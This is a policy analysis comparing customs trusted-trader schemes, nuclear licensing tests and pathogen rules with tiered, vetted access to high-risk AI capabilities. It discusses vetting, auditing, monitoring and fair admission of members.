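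In *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain*, Bakshi and Gans (2010) include the offender's response in their model of CTPAT. CBP first decides how often to inspect containers and audit members, then companies decide whether to join, and finally terrorists choose the container most likely to get through. CBP's best policy is broadly to inspect riskier containers more often, until terrorists have no reason to prefer one container over another. CBP inspects members' containers less often because members' security measures have made them less risky. Under this policy, the expected loss from an attack is lower than it would be without the scheme.

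Bakshi and Gans's result depends on their assumption that joining makes a company's cargo safer. It also depends on audits, since members could otherwise skip the security work and keep the benefits. By their formula, CBP should audit half of the members each year if the penalty for failing an audit equals the benefit of membership. At the time, CBP planned to revalidate each member every three years, and it is now required to do so at least every four. Auditing a quarter of members a year would be enough only if the penalty were three times the benefit. Bakshi and Gans note that their audit rate may be too high because they counted reduced inspection as the only benefit of joining.

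### How AI access differs from cargo

Customs rewards its members with less inspection, whereas an AI developer rewards its members with more capability and can go on monitoring them as closely as before. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes monitoring members more closely than the public. Under one of its schemes, most users could not get help with dual-use work such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be used. Verified researchers could, but the developer would log and monitor them more. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly allows anonymous use of systems for learning, but requires organisations using the most capable systems to identify themselves and have their activity fully logged.

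If a developer does this, a is at least as high as b, and joining does not help an offender hide. However, Anthropic's publicly available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so an offender who joins can get answers that the public cannot, but will leave a record under a verified name.

The record may come too late to prevent harm. Customs usually inspects cargo before releasing it and can seize what it finds, but a developer cannot take back an exploit that a member has already copied. It can close the account and warn possible victims, which helps if the member still needs many answers to finish the attack. When a single answer would be enough to cause serious harm, the developer has to check the request before the model replies.

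Customs officers cannot open every container, but a developer can log every request and have software scan it, except where it has agreed not to keep a customer's data. The main limit is then how much time staff have to review suspicious cases, so a and b in the formula become the rates at which staff review each group's use.

The assumption that misuse is as easy to detect in a member's account as in an ordinary one is also weaker for AI. A request to break into a server would stand out in an ordinary account, but it is normal work for a penetration tester. The log does not show whether the server's owner has agreed to the test. Reviewers would find misuse more easily if members had to declare in advance which systems they were allowed to attack, so that software could flag any other target.

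Some misuse is also more harmful than other misuse. Suppose, as in the first row of the customs table, that members commit 10 percent of the misuse and account for half of all use. Outsiders then commit nine cases of misuse for every one by a member. If a member's misuse does nine times as much harm on average, because the member has a more capable model, members cause half of the total harm. Reviewing members less then has no advantage over reviewing everyone equally, and it is worse than equal review if their misuse is more harmful still. A developer should therefore not reward members with less monitoring of their use of the most dangerous capabilities, even if very few members are dishonest.

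### The case for having no tiers

A developer could instead apply the same safeguards to everyone, and research on airport security gives this option some support. Martonosi and Barnett estimate the chance of stopping an attacker as roughly p + Ce, where p is the chance that ordinary screening works, C is the chance that the system flags the attacker, and e is the extra detection from a close search. Raising p by one percentage point raises the total by one point. With the figures from their lone-attacker example, raising C by one point adds only 0.65 of a point, and raising e by one point adds 0.6. Improving ordinary screening helps more because it also works against attackers the system fails to flag.

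Chakrabarti and Strauss reach a similar conclusion. In their example, an airport using random selection catches 42.8 percent of attackers instead of 29 percent when the success rate of ordinary screening rises from 25 to 40 percent. To match this without better ordinary screening, the profiling system CAPS would have to flag about a third of attackers. A good profile might manage that at first, but attackers could then learn to avoid it.

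Without tiers, an offender has no privileged account to steal and no vetting process to deceive. The developer also avoids the burden of audits and of deciding whom to trust. Approval is weak evidence of how well a customer will control its own staff and systems. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) makes this point about companies admitted to restricted cybersecurity models.

But a single setting for everyone either obstructs defenders or helps criminals, which is the problem that led developers to create tiers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes this as an all-or-nothing choice and proposes giving users different versions of a model according to trust and need. Its training method, GRAM, is meant to keep knowledge of subjects such as virology and cybersecurity separable from the rest of the model. The experiments used fairly small models, with at most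 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). If the method works at full scale, the public version would lack the dangerous capability, so a user could not unlock it with a clever prompt, but somebody would still have to decide who gets the other versions.

Restricted tools such as Claude Security can do some legitimate work without tiers or looser safeguards. As developers get better at offering help through such tools, and at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, fewer people will need special access. Tiers are most useful for the remaining work, such as authorised attack testing, where an honest user and a criminal may need exactly the same answer.

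Even then, restricting a model protects people only while offenders lack a good substitute. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models have become much better at hacking, which increasingly worries researchers. Once criminals can get a capability elsewhere, withholding it from defenders does more harm than good, so a developer should move it to a lower tier or release it to everyone.

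## Vetting applicants

Trusted-trader schemes put applicants through up to five checks. None of them shows directly what a company will do once it is a member:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real person or registered company is behind the application | What they plan to do |
| Record of offences | The certifier knows of no past offences | Offences that nobody detected, or that only another authority knows about |
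| Solvency | The applicant can meet its financial commitments | Whether it is honest |
| Written security profile | The applicant can describe adequate security | Whether the description is true |
| Site visit | The measures exist at that place on that day | Other sites and other days |

According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's record check covers the applicant company, whoever runs or controls it, and the employees who handle its customs affairs. Customs authorities also check solvency, partly because importers owe duties. An AI developer has less need to check solvency, and doing so would exclude some good independent researchers and reveal little about applicants' intentions.

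The written profile and the site visit depend on each other, because a profile is only a set of claims until somebody checks it. The early history of CTPAT shows the problems with granting benefits based on the claims alone.

### Benefits before validation in CTPAT

When CTPAT opened in November 2001, CBP gave companies benefits as soon as they applied, without reviewing their paperwork. In February 2004 it began to review the security profile first and, for importers, to search customs and intelligence records for past violations. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) points out that companies still received benefits before validation, when nobody had yet confirmed that the measures in their profiles existed.

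The paper review rarely kept anyone out. CBP found shortcomings in about 20 percent of profiles, but its policy was to help the company correct the profile rather than reject it. An importer passed the record search if CBP found nothing negative, and a company set up the month before would have had nothing negative to find. Officials told GAO that they had denied benefits to few members.

By November 2004, CBP had validated 409 of about 4,200 certified members. GAO puts this at about 10 percent, and Buxbaum's *Audits, hearings raise doubts about benefits of C-TPAT, CSI* at 11 percent. Importers had the most to gain from the delay in validation. At a Senate hearing in May 2005, Senator Norm Coleman said that members' cargo got seven times fewer inspections, and that CBP had yet to validate 94 percent of the importers receiving this benefit.

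CBP originally planned to validate every member within three years of certification. But membership grew from about 1,700 in January 2003 to 7,312 in November 2004, and CBP had hired only 40 specialists by August 2004. At its average pace over the first three years, CBP would have needed almost 28 more years to validate the remaining certified members. It dropped the target without setting another, although it had 2,079 validations under way by the time of the hearing.

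The validations were not rigorous. CBP and the company agreed on which security measures to examine and which sites to visit. CBP had no minimum standard for a validation, and it discouraged its specialists from using a set checklist because it did not want to appear to be conducting an audit. In one case, a major retailer imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia, but the team reviewed facilities in Central America. GAO saw only six files, all chosen by CBP, so it could not tell how common such mismatches were.

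CBP replied that GAO put too much emphasis on validation, since CTPAT was a voluntary partnership and only one of several layers of protection. GAO answered that a layered system works only if each layer is effective. GAO's answer is stronger, because CTPAT's main benefit is a lower chance of inspection. A false profile that gets a company past the application stage therefore also weakens the next layer, inspection.

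### Tiered benefits

CBP responded by dividing importers' benefits into the three tiers that CTPAT still uses, and Congress wrote the tiers into law in 2006. CBP grants the first tier before validation, and the law capped that tier's risk-score reduction at 20 percent of the threshold for high-risk cargo. By the end of 2007, CBP had validated 79 percent of certified members.

GAO looked again in 2008 and found that the tiers covered only importers, about 48 percent of members. Carriers, customs brokers, foreign manufacturers and others still received all their benefits before anyone had verified their security. CBP had considered tiers for them but could not think of any further benefits to hold back. These members gained mostly from the business that came with the status, which they had from the day CBP certified them.

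GAO also found weaknesses in how CBP validated importers and others:

- A site visit lasted between 4 and 12 hours. CBP did not test whether security measures worked, which it considered impractical for a voluntary scheme with partners abroad.
- Specialists recorded their findings in an electronic questionnaire of between about 250 and more than 900 lines, in which every answer was "no" until someone changed it. A "no" could mean that the company lacked a measure, that the question did not apply or that the specialist had skipped it.
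- Some members had paid for audits of their own security. CBP did not require its specialists to use the results, and the 11 whom GAO interviewed did not.
- CBP could raise an importer to a higher tier before the company had made the changes that the validation report required, and had no systematic way of checking that it made them later.

New importers still get conditional benefits before CBP visits them. This is easier to defend than the original policy because the benefits are smaller. But the one-year deadline for validation is not strict, so a backlog could again leave many companies with benefits before anyone has checked whether they deserve them.

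### Undefined offences in the EU

EU customs authorities examine applicants before granting the status, so the scheme avoids CTPAT's original mistake. It has had trouble with the record check instead. A company cannot become an authorised economic operator if it has committed a serious infringement, or repeated infringements, of customs or tax rules in the course of its business. EU law did not define "serious" or "repeated", and the European Court of Auditors found that the five countries it visited applied the words differently:

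| Country | Serious infringement | Repeated infringements |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | A fine above 25,000 leva (about €12,800) for a customs offence or 15,000 leva (about €7,700) for a tax offence | A similar infringement within a year; infringements in different areas do not count |
| Netherlands | A crime for which pre-trial detention is allowed, meaning one punishable by at least four years in prison | No clear definition, decided case by case |
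| Denmark, Ireland, Spain | No clear definition, decided case by case | No clear definition, decided case by case |

A fine large enough to disqualify a company in Bulgaria might not disqualify it in the Netherlands if the offence carried a short maximum sentence. In the other three countries, an applicant could not know in advance whether it would be disqualified. These differences matter across the EU because trusted-trader status is valid in every member state.

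According to the auditors, a company's head office could obtain the status despite serious or repeated infringements by its branch in another country, if that country has no clear definition of "serious" or "repeated". Customs officials in several countries told the auditors that the Commission's guidelines on this criterion were too limited, and that some traders had become authorised even though they had probably committed such infringements.

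Under Bulgaria's approach, a company that knows the limits can stay just below them, and fines for unrelated offences never add up to "repeated" infringements. Case-by-case judgement avoids both problems but gives similar companies different results. A certifier can combine the two by publishing a list of offences that always disqualify an applicant and keeping the power to refuse other applicants if it gives written reasons.

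### When a consulted authority does not reply

To find out about a branch abroad, the authority handling an application consults its counterpart in the other country. The counterpart is not obliged to answer, but if it doesn't do so within 80 days, the law treats the criteria it was asked about as met. From 2019 to 2022, authorities in 15 countries failed to answer 94 of 1,071 consultations, or about 9 percent, according to Commission figures cited by the European Court of Auditors. In some of those cases, the silent authority may have known of an offence.

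The auditors recommended making replies mandatory and clarifying what counts as a serious or repeated infringement, both by 2025. The European Commission's *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023) accepts both recommendations. The Commission intended to address the missing replies in the coming customs reform and the definitions mainly in guidance, but it would not commit to the content of future legislation.

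The reform is now law, but it does not settle the question. The text from the Council of the European Union leaves the procedure for these consultations, "including the deadlines for replying", to detailed rules that the Commission must adopt. The article on AEO applications does not specify what happens if an authority misses the deadline. The 80-day rule is in similar detailed rules from 2015, so the Commission could drop it or adopt it again. In its summary, *Europe Council and Parliament Agree on EU Customs Reform* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding expected the new legislation to apply in full 12 months after publication, which would be September 2027.

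The new code also keeps the test of "serious" or "repeated" infringements and again leaves the Commission to specify how authorities should apply it. It extends the record check to other laws that customs enforces, such as product safety rules, but only where the authority granting the status knows of the offence. The authority will often depend on others to report these offences, so it could miss more than before when a consultation goes unanswered.

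The code handles delay by the deciding authority more cautiously. If that authority fails to say within 60 days whether an application is complete, the application goes forward for examination, but the company gets no benefits yet. A late decision can count only as a refusal. Only the consulted authority's silence has counted in favour of admission, and that authority may be the only one that knows about the offence.

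### Invented companies that applied for licences

The CTPAT and EU findings concern gaps in procedure and do not show whether a dishonest applicant would get through. GAO has tested this in the licensing of radioactive materials in the United States. Many businesses use small amounts of these materials in industrial instruments, but someone who collected enough could build a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive contamination. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences in some states, and state regulators issue them in others.

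In GAO's first test, described in *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and applied for licences, one from the NRC and one from a state regulator. The NRC granted the licence without visiting the company. The state regulator said it would have to visit first, and the investigators withdrew that application. They then altered a copy of the NRC licence so that it appeared to allow much larger purchases, and suppliers offered to sell them instruments containing enough material to be dangerous.

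After regulators tightened their checks, including by visiting applicants they did not know, GAO tried again with three invented companies. Its second report, *Nuclear Security* (2016), describes the results. Two of the applications failed because regulators examined them closely enough. In the third case, the regulator granted the licence after accepting written and spoken promises that the company would introduce security measures later. The investigators then obtained commitments from suppliers that together would have given them a larger and more dangerous quantity than the licence was meant to allow.

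Five applications are too few to estimate how often a false one succeeds. But in 2007 the investigators withdrew at the prospect of a visit. In 2016 a stricter procedure failed because an official accepted promises instead of evidence. A visit helps most when the official has to see the security measures working before approving the application.

The suppliers made a separate mistake in 2007 by trusting a document from the buyer when the regulator could have told them what the licence really allowed. An AI developer faces the same risk when an applicant sends a client's letter, a professional certificate or a redacted report. The developer should confirm the document with the issuer, using contact details it finds independently, because an applicant who can forge a letter can also supply a false telephone number.

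### Who someone is and what they will do

An identity check doesn't establish what an applicant intends to do. If GAO's investigators had used their real names, a good check would have confirmed them, but it would also have confirmed a real company whose owners planned to misuse the material. The AI programmes can check identity more reliably than intent, using measures such as OpenAI's ID checks and security keys.

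Identity checks still discourage offenders who do not want to leave their names, let a developer recognise someone it has already refused or removed, and give investigators a person to find after an attack. They do much less against someone with no record who expects not to be caught, or who lives where the police will not act.

Evidence of skill is also an ambiguous guide to intent. A long list of discovered software flaws shows that a researcher can find flaws and has reported some, but not whether they kept others to sell. Certificates in offensive security are even weaker evidence of intent, since a criminal can pass the same exam.

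A developer can learn more by asking about a specific project than by asking for a general purpose. Anyone can claim to do "security research", but a plan to test a named hospital's patient portal in March, with the hospital's agreement, includes facts that others can confirm or deny. Reviewers can also compare the plan with the member's later requests. OpenAI already does this in biology, where members may do only the research described in their applications.

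Different applicants can offer different evidence:

| Applicant | Useful evidence | Who could confirm it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Several years of credited reports; a maintainer's role in an established open-source project | The software makers that received the reports; other maintainers | What the researcher does with flaws that nobody else knows about |
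| University laboratory | A funded project, a named lead scientist and approval from the university's safety committee | The university's research office; the funder | Which students and visitors will use the access |
| Company | Past clients, a trading history and written permission from the owners of the systems it will test | The clients and system owners | What happens when staff leave or the company is sold |

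Independent researchers are the hardest applicants to vet. They have no employer to discipline them and no office worth visiting, and talented beginners have no history to show. A developer that insists on a long record will turn away many honest people, and applying is already a proportionally larger burden for small applicants. The developer could instead start beginners on less dangerous work, such as analysing the code of a project whose maintainer has agreed to receive the results. A few months of reports confirmed by the maintainer would count as a record.

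A university can vouch for its scientists, but its reputation is weak evidence about any one laboratory. The research office may know that a grant exists without knowing what the group does from day to day. A developer should therefore ask the safety committee what it approved and compare the answer with the application. A short video interview with the lead scientist would also help, because someone who has planned a project can normally explain why it needs the restricted capability rather than an ordinary model.

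A company can supply plenty of paperwork, but much of it is easy to produce, and GAO's invented companies had paperwork too. Anthropic asks some small testing firms for a recent client reference or record of work. This is a reasonable start, but the check would be stronger if the developer always contacted the client. Even a good trading history reflects past owners and staff, so a sale of the company should trigger a new review.

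### Admission rules for an AI access tier

No combination of this evidence proves what an applicant will do, so the rules have to limit the damage when vetting fails. An AI developer could limit a new member's access until validation, much as Anthropic grants a lower tier while it considers a higher one. A developer can also withhold more than CBP could from carriers and brokers, because it can restrict the model, the type of task, the number of requests and the systems that the member may test.

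A developer cannot take back a working exploit, so provisional members should not get any capability for which a single answer could cause serious harm. They could still get help understanding malicious software or fixing their own code.

Provisional access should also end on a fixed date unless the developer has completed its check. Otherwise a growing programme can end up like CTPAT in 2004, when most members had the benefits but few had been visited. A developer that cannot validate members as fast as it admits them should slow admissions or hire more reviewers.

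The EU's experience supports a second rule, that a developer should not grant access because someone failed to answer an inquiry. A developer may ask a university, a client, a government agency or an outside identity-checking company about an applicant. If no answer comes, the question remains open and the applicant keeps whatever lower access they have. Honest applicants may therefore have to wait because others are slow to reply. At the EU's non-response rate, about one inquiry in eleven would stall. To limit these delays, the developer should follow up on the inquiry, tell the applicant what is missing and accept equivalent evidence from someone else.

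The developer should also write down what disqualifies an applicant. Google's programme doesn't define a bad record, so two reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same company. A published list might include a conviction for computer crime within a set number of years, a false statement in the application, or removal from another developer's programme for misuse. The developer should specify whether each item applies only to the organisation or also to its owners, managers and users. It can publish these rules and still keep its detection methods secret.

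Even good rules will exclude some honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them intend harm. If vetting rejects nine of those 10 and 5 percent of the honest applicants, it turns away about 50 honest people, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of bad intent. Before refusing, the developer should give its reasons where it safely can and let the applicant respond, as EU customs normally must. It should still keep a record of refusals to recognise repeat attempts, but reserve penalties such as a long ban for applicants it has caught lying.

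Finally, an organisation should name the people who will use its access. Developers now largely leave this choice to the organisation, so a reputable employer can bring in someone the developer would have refused as an individual. The EU's checks on an applicant's managers and customs staff are a useful model. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer could verify each user's identity and match the user to an approved project. For less dangerous ones, the organisation could do the checks itself and send the developer an up-to-date list of users. Either way, each user needs a separate login, because a shared account would hide who made a request.

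## What certification costs members and what they get for it

In a trusted-trader scheme, applicants, members and the certifier all spend money and staff time on vetting and later checks, and face delays because of them. Stricter vetting usually increases this audit burden. Companies weigh their share of it against the benefits of membership, and some honest ones decide not to join.

### What CTPAT members spend

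The most detailed figures come from a survey that the University of Virginia carried out for CBP in early 2007. Diop and Hartman (2007), in *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey*, report that 1,756 of about 6,000 invited members replied. The table shows what members spent on average to meet CTPAT's criteria, for four of the larger items:

| Company's annual revenue | Physical security | Staff to set up or manage membership | Cargo security | IT systems |
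|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | $16,739 | $9,808 | $6,488 | $6,570 |
| $10 million to $100 million | $23,160 | $24,220 | $14,090 | $27,160 |
| $100 million to $10 billion | $43,718 | $39,523 | $18,577 | $53,979 |
| $10 billion or more | $98,673 | $67,317 | $45,619 | $44,862 |

Each average covers only the companies that gave a figure for that item, so adding up a row does not give a typical company's total. Large companies spent more in dollars than small ones but far less as a share of revenue. The smallest group's average for physical security would be 0.17 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 million, while the largest group's average would be 0.001 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

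A few big spenders pull these averages up. Importers' average yearly spending on supply chain security rose from $35,006 in the last full year before joining to $66,353 in 2005, while the median rose from $2,000 to $10,000. Joining may not explain all of this increase, since companies faced many new security demands after 2001.

Joining was cheap for many members because they already had most of the security measures. Half of the companies in the 2007 survey had met most or nearly all of the criteria before they applied. A later survey found much the same, according to CT Strategies' *A Holistic Assessment of CBP's CTPAT Program*. A company starting from nothing would pay more and has a stronger reason to stay out, so members' costs probably understate what non-members would face. In FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI*, Hartman warned that small companies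 new to security might face large set-up costs.

Other estimates have the same gap. A study hosted by ABAC, the business advisory council of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, concluded that CTPAT and two related security programmes had a "light footprint" on global trade. But its researchers had not interviewed small firms or companies in the region's developing economies, and expected that including them would raise the average cost significantly.

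### What members get in return

In 2007, 33 percent of CTPAT members thought the benefits outweighed the costs, 24 percent thought the two were about equal, and 26 percent said it was too early to tell. Members were more positive in a later survey by CT Strategies for the Department of Homeland Security, in which about half said the benefits were greater and another three in ten said the two were equal (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021, *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program*).

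Long-standing members are more likely than new ones to see a net benefit. In a 2010 survey reported in the brochure *Balancing Supply Chain Security and Economic Efficiency*, the share was 30 percent among companies in their first year and 48 percent among those certified for more than five years. One reason may be that companies gain more as they rise through the tiers. Another may be that companies that gain little leave, so later surveys don't include them.

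Certification does not necessarily save members money. The logistics company MIQ (2014) quotes CBP as acknowledging in 2011 that costs were "offset by savings in only a minority of cases". Members also value benefits that are hard to price, such as a better reputation and more predictable deliveries.

The main benefit that CBP advertises, fewer inspections, is hard for a company to detect. In 2007, 35 percent of importers said membership had reduced their inspections, on average by about half, while 44 percent had noticed no change and 7 percent reported an increase. But CBP's overall examination rate rose from 8.7 percent in 2002 to 21.6 percent in 2006, so an importer whose inspections stayed level may still have had fewer than it would have had outside the scheme.

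CBP could not measure the benefit reliably either. From 2012 it used a tool called the Dashboard to compare how often it examined shipments from members and non-members, and how long it took to process them. GAO found in 2017 that the data were too unreliable for this purpose, so CBP could not be sure that members had consistently received the benefits it publicised. CBP later found that its systems recorded the wrong status for some members, and finished correcting those records in March 2019. Officials also told Gina and colleagues in interviews that many of the port officers who deliver the benefits did not know much about CTPAT.

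Many companies join because their business partners require it. In 2007, 62 percent of members other than importers said this was their main reason. Gina and colleagues describe road carriers as effectively bound to the scheme, because many importers will hire only certified carriers. In their survey, 83 percent of members had never considered leaving, but a carrier may stay to keep its contracts even if customs treats it no better than before.

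### The dispute over benefits in the EU

The European Court of Auditors surveyed authorised operators in the EU about three of the benefits the law promises them. Sixty percent had noticed fewer checks, 49 percent had received advance notice of a check and 35 percent had received priority treatment. The auditors also found that some countries gave certain benefits only to traders with particular roles in the supply chain, and that countries rarely recognised operators certified outside the EU.

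In BusinessEurope's *Working towards real advantages for Authorised Economic Operators* (2021), five business associations complained to the European Commission that companies had invested heavily in the status but still could not use simplifications such as self-assessment. Self-assessment would let a company calculate its own duties and declare them periodically. The associations said that many companies doubted whether the benefits justified the costs, and that a growing number of smaller firms had to seek the status anyway to keep their place in supply chains. The associations were lobbying for lighter rules and gave no cost figures.

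The European Commission replied to the auditors that the law sometimes allows customs to withhold a benefit. For example, customs need not announce a check if a warning would jeopardise it. Companies that customs never selected for a check would also have received no advance notice or priority, so the survey figures do not show how many members were denied a benefit they were due. But the Commission visited every member state between 2019 and 2022 and found that only some clearly granted the benefits as the law requires.

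The Commission also cited a forthcoming study in which a large majority of authorised operators considered the benefits greater than the costs. This is compatible with the associations' complaint if members gain mainly from customers who prefer certified suppliers. The finding does not show what companies outside the scheme think.

### When a government withdraws a benefit

Members can also lose a benefit through no fault of their own. Under the US "validated end-user" programme, approved foreign sites can receive specified American technology without a separate export licence for each shipment. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix relied on it to bring American equipment into their factories in China.

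On 29 August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the status from those factories at the end of the year. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, said its plant in Nanjing would lose the status too. The department called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but did not accuse the chipmakers of breaking the conditions attached to it. It planned to grant licences for what the factories needed to keep running, but not for expansion or upgrades, and expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Reuters reported in December that Samsung and SK Hynix had received approvals for 2026, which they would have to renew annually.

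The chipmakers had about four months to prepare. Members of an AI access tier have no such assurance, since developers reserve the right to change or withdraw access. A security team that builds its daily work around a restricted model could lose access because of a government order or a change in the developer's policy. If nobody suspects misuse and the law allows it, the developer should give members a fixed notice period so they can finish current work and arrange a substitute.

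### Why small firms stay out

Small firms have more difficulty joining CTPAT than benefiting from it, and small importers that do join seem to gain at least as much as large ones. In 2007, 34 percent of importers with revenue of $10 billion or more reported fewer inspections, compared with 40 to 52 percent in the smaller size groups.

*Why the Weak Links* (ASIS International, 2006) reports a survey of small and medium-sized firms in which 79 percent had considered joining CTPAT but only 8 percent understood how to apply. *Small firms fail to see benefits of joining C-TPAT* (FreightWaves) reports a survey by Trade Bridge, which found that 37 percent of small firms lacked the time or money to apply and that more than half said neither CBP nor their customs brokers had ever invited them. Trade Bridge emailed about 8,000 addresses and got little more than 100 replies, so its percentages are only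 rough.

Before Australia set up its trusted-trader scheme, Widdowson, Blegen and colleagues (2014) consulted 212 people from the trade and transport industry, which also funded their study, *Review of accredited operator schemes*. They warn that small and even medium-sized traders may not find accreditation worthwhile. An earlier Australian scheme had already failed because companies saw too little benefit in it.

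Companies lose more by staying out of a scheme as it grows. Widdowson and colleagues note that certified companies are often reluctant to take on uncertified suppliers, because an unknown supplier could endanger their own certification. The same could happen with tiered AI access if clients started to treat approval as a mark of quality and hired only security firms that had it. A small firm without approval could then lose work as well as access to the model.

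### Pathogen rules and research output

Heavy auditing can leave researchers with fewer results. US laboratories need federal approval to work with "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. Congress tightened the rules after mailed anthrax spores killed five people in 2001. Laboratories must now register and secure the agents, and the government checks the background of everyone with access.

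Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for effects on research by counting scientific papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, and dividing by the funding for each. For comparison they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their results:

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
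|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered by the rules) | 26 | 17 |

Output per dollar also fell for *Klebsiella*, so the rules cannot explain the whole decline. If output for anthrax and Ebola had fallen in the same proportion, anthrax research would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars and Ebola research about 9. Actual output was well below that level for anthrax and closer to it for Ebola.

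Morse lists other possible causes. The kind of research may have changed, laboratory animals became more expensive, and universities expected scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants. Funding also rose sharply after 2001, and new laboratories spend money for some time before they publish. These objections are reasonable, although Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps enforce the rules, and co-chaired the committee that drew up their original framework. The rules probably made research less efficient, but the study cannot show by how much.

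The total number of papers and the number of institutions involved both went up. New scientists entered the field, though many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

Researchers' own accounts suggest that the rules burdened their work. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. Wilkie reports in *Today's World* that Nancy Connell, who had $3 million from the Department of Defense to study how people respond to anthrax infection, waited years for the strain the study needed. Even so, 93 percent of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

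### Who might be left out of AI access tiers

The entry requirements for AI tiers are cheaper to meet than CTPAT's, but they still favour large organisations:

- **Small defenders.** A town council or clinic may have one person looking after all its computers. That person may never hear of the programme or find time to apply.
- **Independent researchers.** They cannot get the tiers for authorised attacks, however skilled they are.
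- **Universities.** Students and visitors come and go, so keeping a list of approved users takes constant work. A large university has staff for this, while a small college may have to ask the scientists to do it themselves.
- **Applicants in poorer countries.** A subscription, a security key and a professional certificate cost them a larger share of their income. The developer's reviewers may also struggle to check a local company register or a reference in an unfamiliar language.

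The argument for wide access is that attackers choose the weakest target. A large bank can hire experts and buy other tools, while a small clinic may have no substitute for the restricted model. Much widely used software also depends on a few volunteers, whose fixes protect everyone who installs them. Early access matters too, because defenders have limited time before criminals get similar capabilities.

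The argument for a small membership is that each new member adds risk. Suppose each member has a 0.1 percent chance per year of misusing a capability or letting someone steal it. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is then about 18 percent with 200 members and about 86 percent with 2,000. A larger membership also leaves reviewers less time for each member, as CBP found when CTPAT expanded faster than its staff could validate companies.

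How much weight this deserves depends on the harm that one incident could do. A developer should admit another applicant if:

expected benefit > (chance of misuse × harm from misuse) + cost of vetting and monitoring

If a member misuses help with analysing malicious software, the harm is usually limited and the developer can close the account. Admitting thousands of members may then be reasonable, since the benefits grow with the number of defenders. If one answer could help someone start an epidemic, even a tiny chance of misuse outweighs most benefits, so the developer should admit only the few people whose work depends on the capability. Cybersecurity tiers can therefore be much larger than the most sensitive biology tiers, and the two should not share a membership policy.

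### Making access fairer

Matching the requirements to the danger of each capability would remove some of the burden without admitting riskier people to the most dangerous work. The select-agent rules at first imposed the same controls on every agent, which made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones harder. In 2010 a presidential order told the agencies to identify the most dangerous agents, now called Tier 1, and set separate security standards for them. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) explains that a laboratory with a Tier 1 agent needs at least three security barriers and continuing assessments of its staff. Laboratories that hold only other agents do not have to meet these extra requirements.

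But the government has published no criteria for moving an agent out of the top tier. That tier began with 13 agents, and the government has added two and removed none. AI capabilities can become less sensitive within months, so a developer should set a review date for each capability it restricts and publish the conditions for moving that capability to a lower tier.

People who cannot qualify alone could apply through a sponsor. Widdowson and colleagues suggest that a small exporter could enter a secure supply chain by shipping through an accredited freight company, without getting full accreditation itself. For AI, the sponsor could be a university, a foundation that supports open-source software, or a poorer country's national cyberattack response team. The sponsor would verify each researcher's identity, approve the project and supervise the work, while the developer would give each person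 a separate login and monitor its use as usual.

A sponsor that neglects this duty should lose the right to sponsor others. But a sponsor that risked losing all its own access over one person's misconduct would probably sponsor only people it already knew. For more sensitive work, the sponsor's staff could run the model themselves and give the researcher only the results. Developers could also pay for security keys and subscriptions where cost is the only obstacle.

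Certifiers can save applicants effort by sharing evidence. Singapore's customs scheme and its air cargo security scheme draw on each other's certifications, and Widdowson and colleagues report plans for a single audit and application. AI developers could accept a recent identity check or security audit from another certifier and ask only about what it did not cover.

Applicants also need to know how long a decision will take. Anthropic publishes target times for two of its tiers, but applicants cannot tell from a target how long people wait. Developers should publish actual waiting times and refusal rates by applicant type and country, to show whether small or foreign applicants fare worse. If a reviewer misses the target, a more senior reviewer should take over the case and tell the applicant the reason for the delay.

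Applicants should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Automated identity checks make mistakes, and an independent researcher has no account manager to call. A short procedure can be enough, in which the applicant replies to the developer's reasons and a second reviewer then decides by a fixed date.

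## Checking members, their branches and their partners after admission

A company that passes vetting can later change owners, lose its best staff or hire a careless supplier. The certifier may also raise its standards, and long-standing members may never have had to meet the new ones. Customs authorities therefore have to keep checking members, and the US and EU schemes have both fallen behind on parts of this work.

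### CTPAT's workload and criteria

Revalidating almost 11,000 members at least every four years means about 2,750 revalidations a year, or 17 to 18 for each of the 157 people who ran CTPAT in 2025. The specialists who visit companies each handle more than that, since some of the 157 work at headquarters. They also vet applicants, validate new members and look into incidents.

CBP cannot easily show whether 157 people are enough. The SAFE Port Act requires an annual plan that matches the scheme's resources to its expected workload. GAO found that CBP had no such plan and that officials had not known it was required. Officials did plan validations and revalidations, which another part of the Act covers. But they did not estimate the work that security incidents would cause, partly because they did not expect members to be involved in any, although members are involved in some every year. Staff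 handle these cases as they arise, which takes time from other work.

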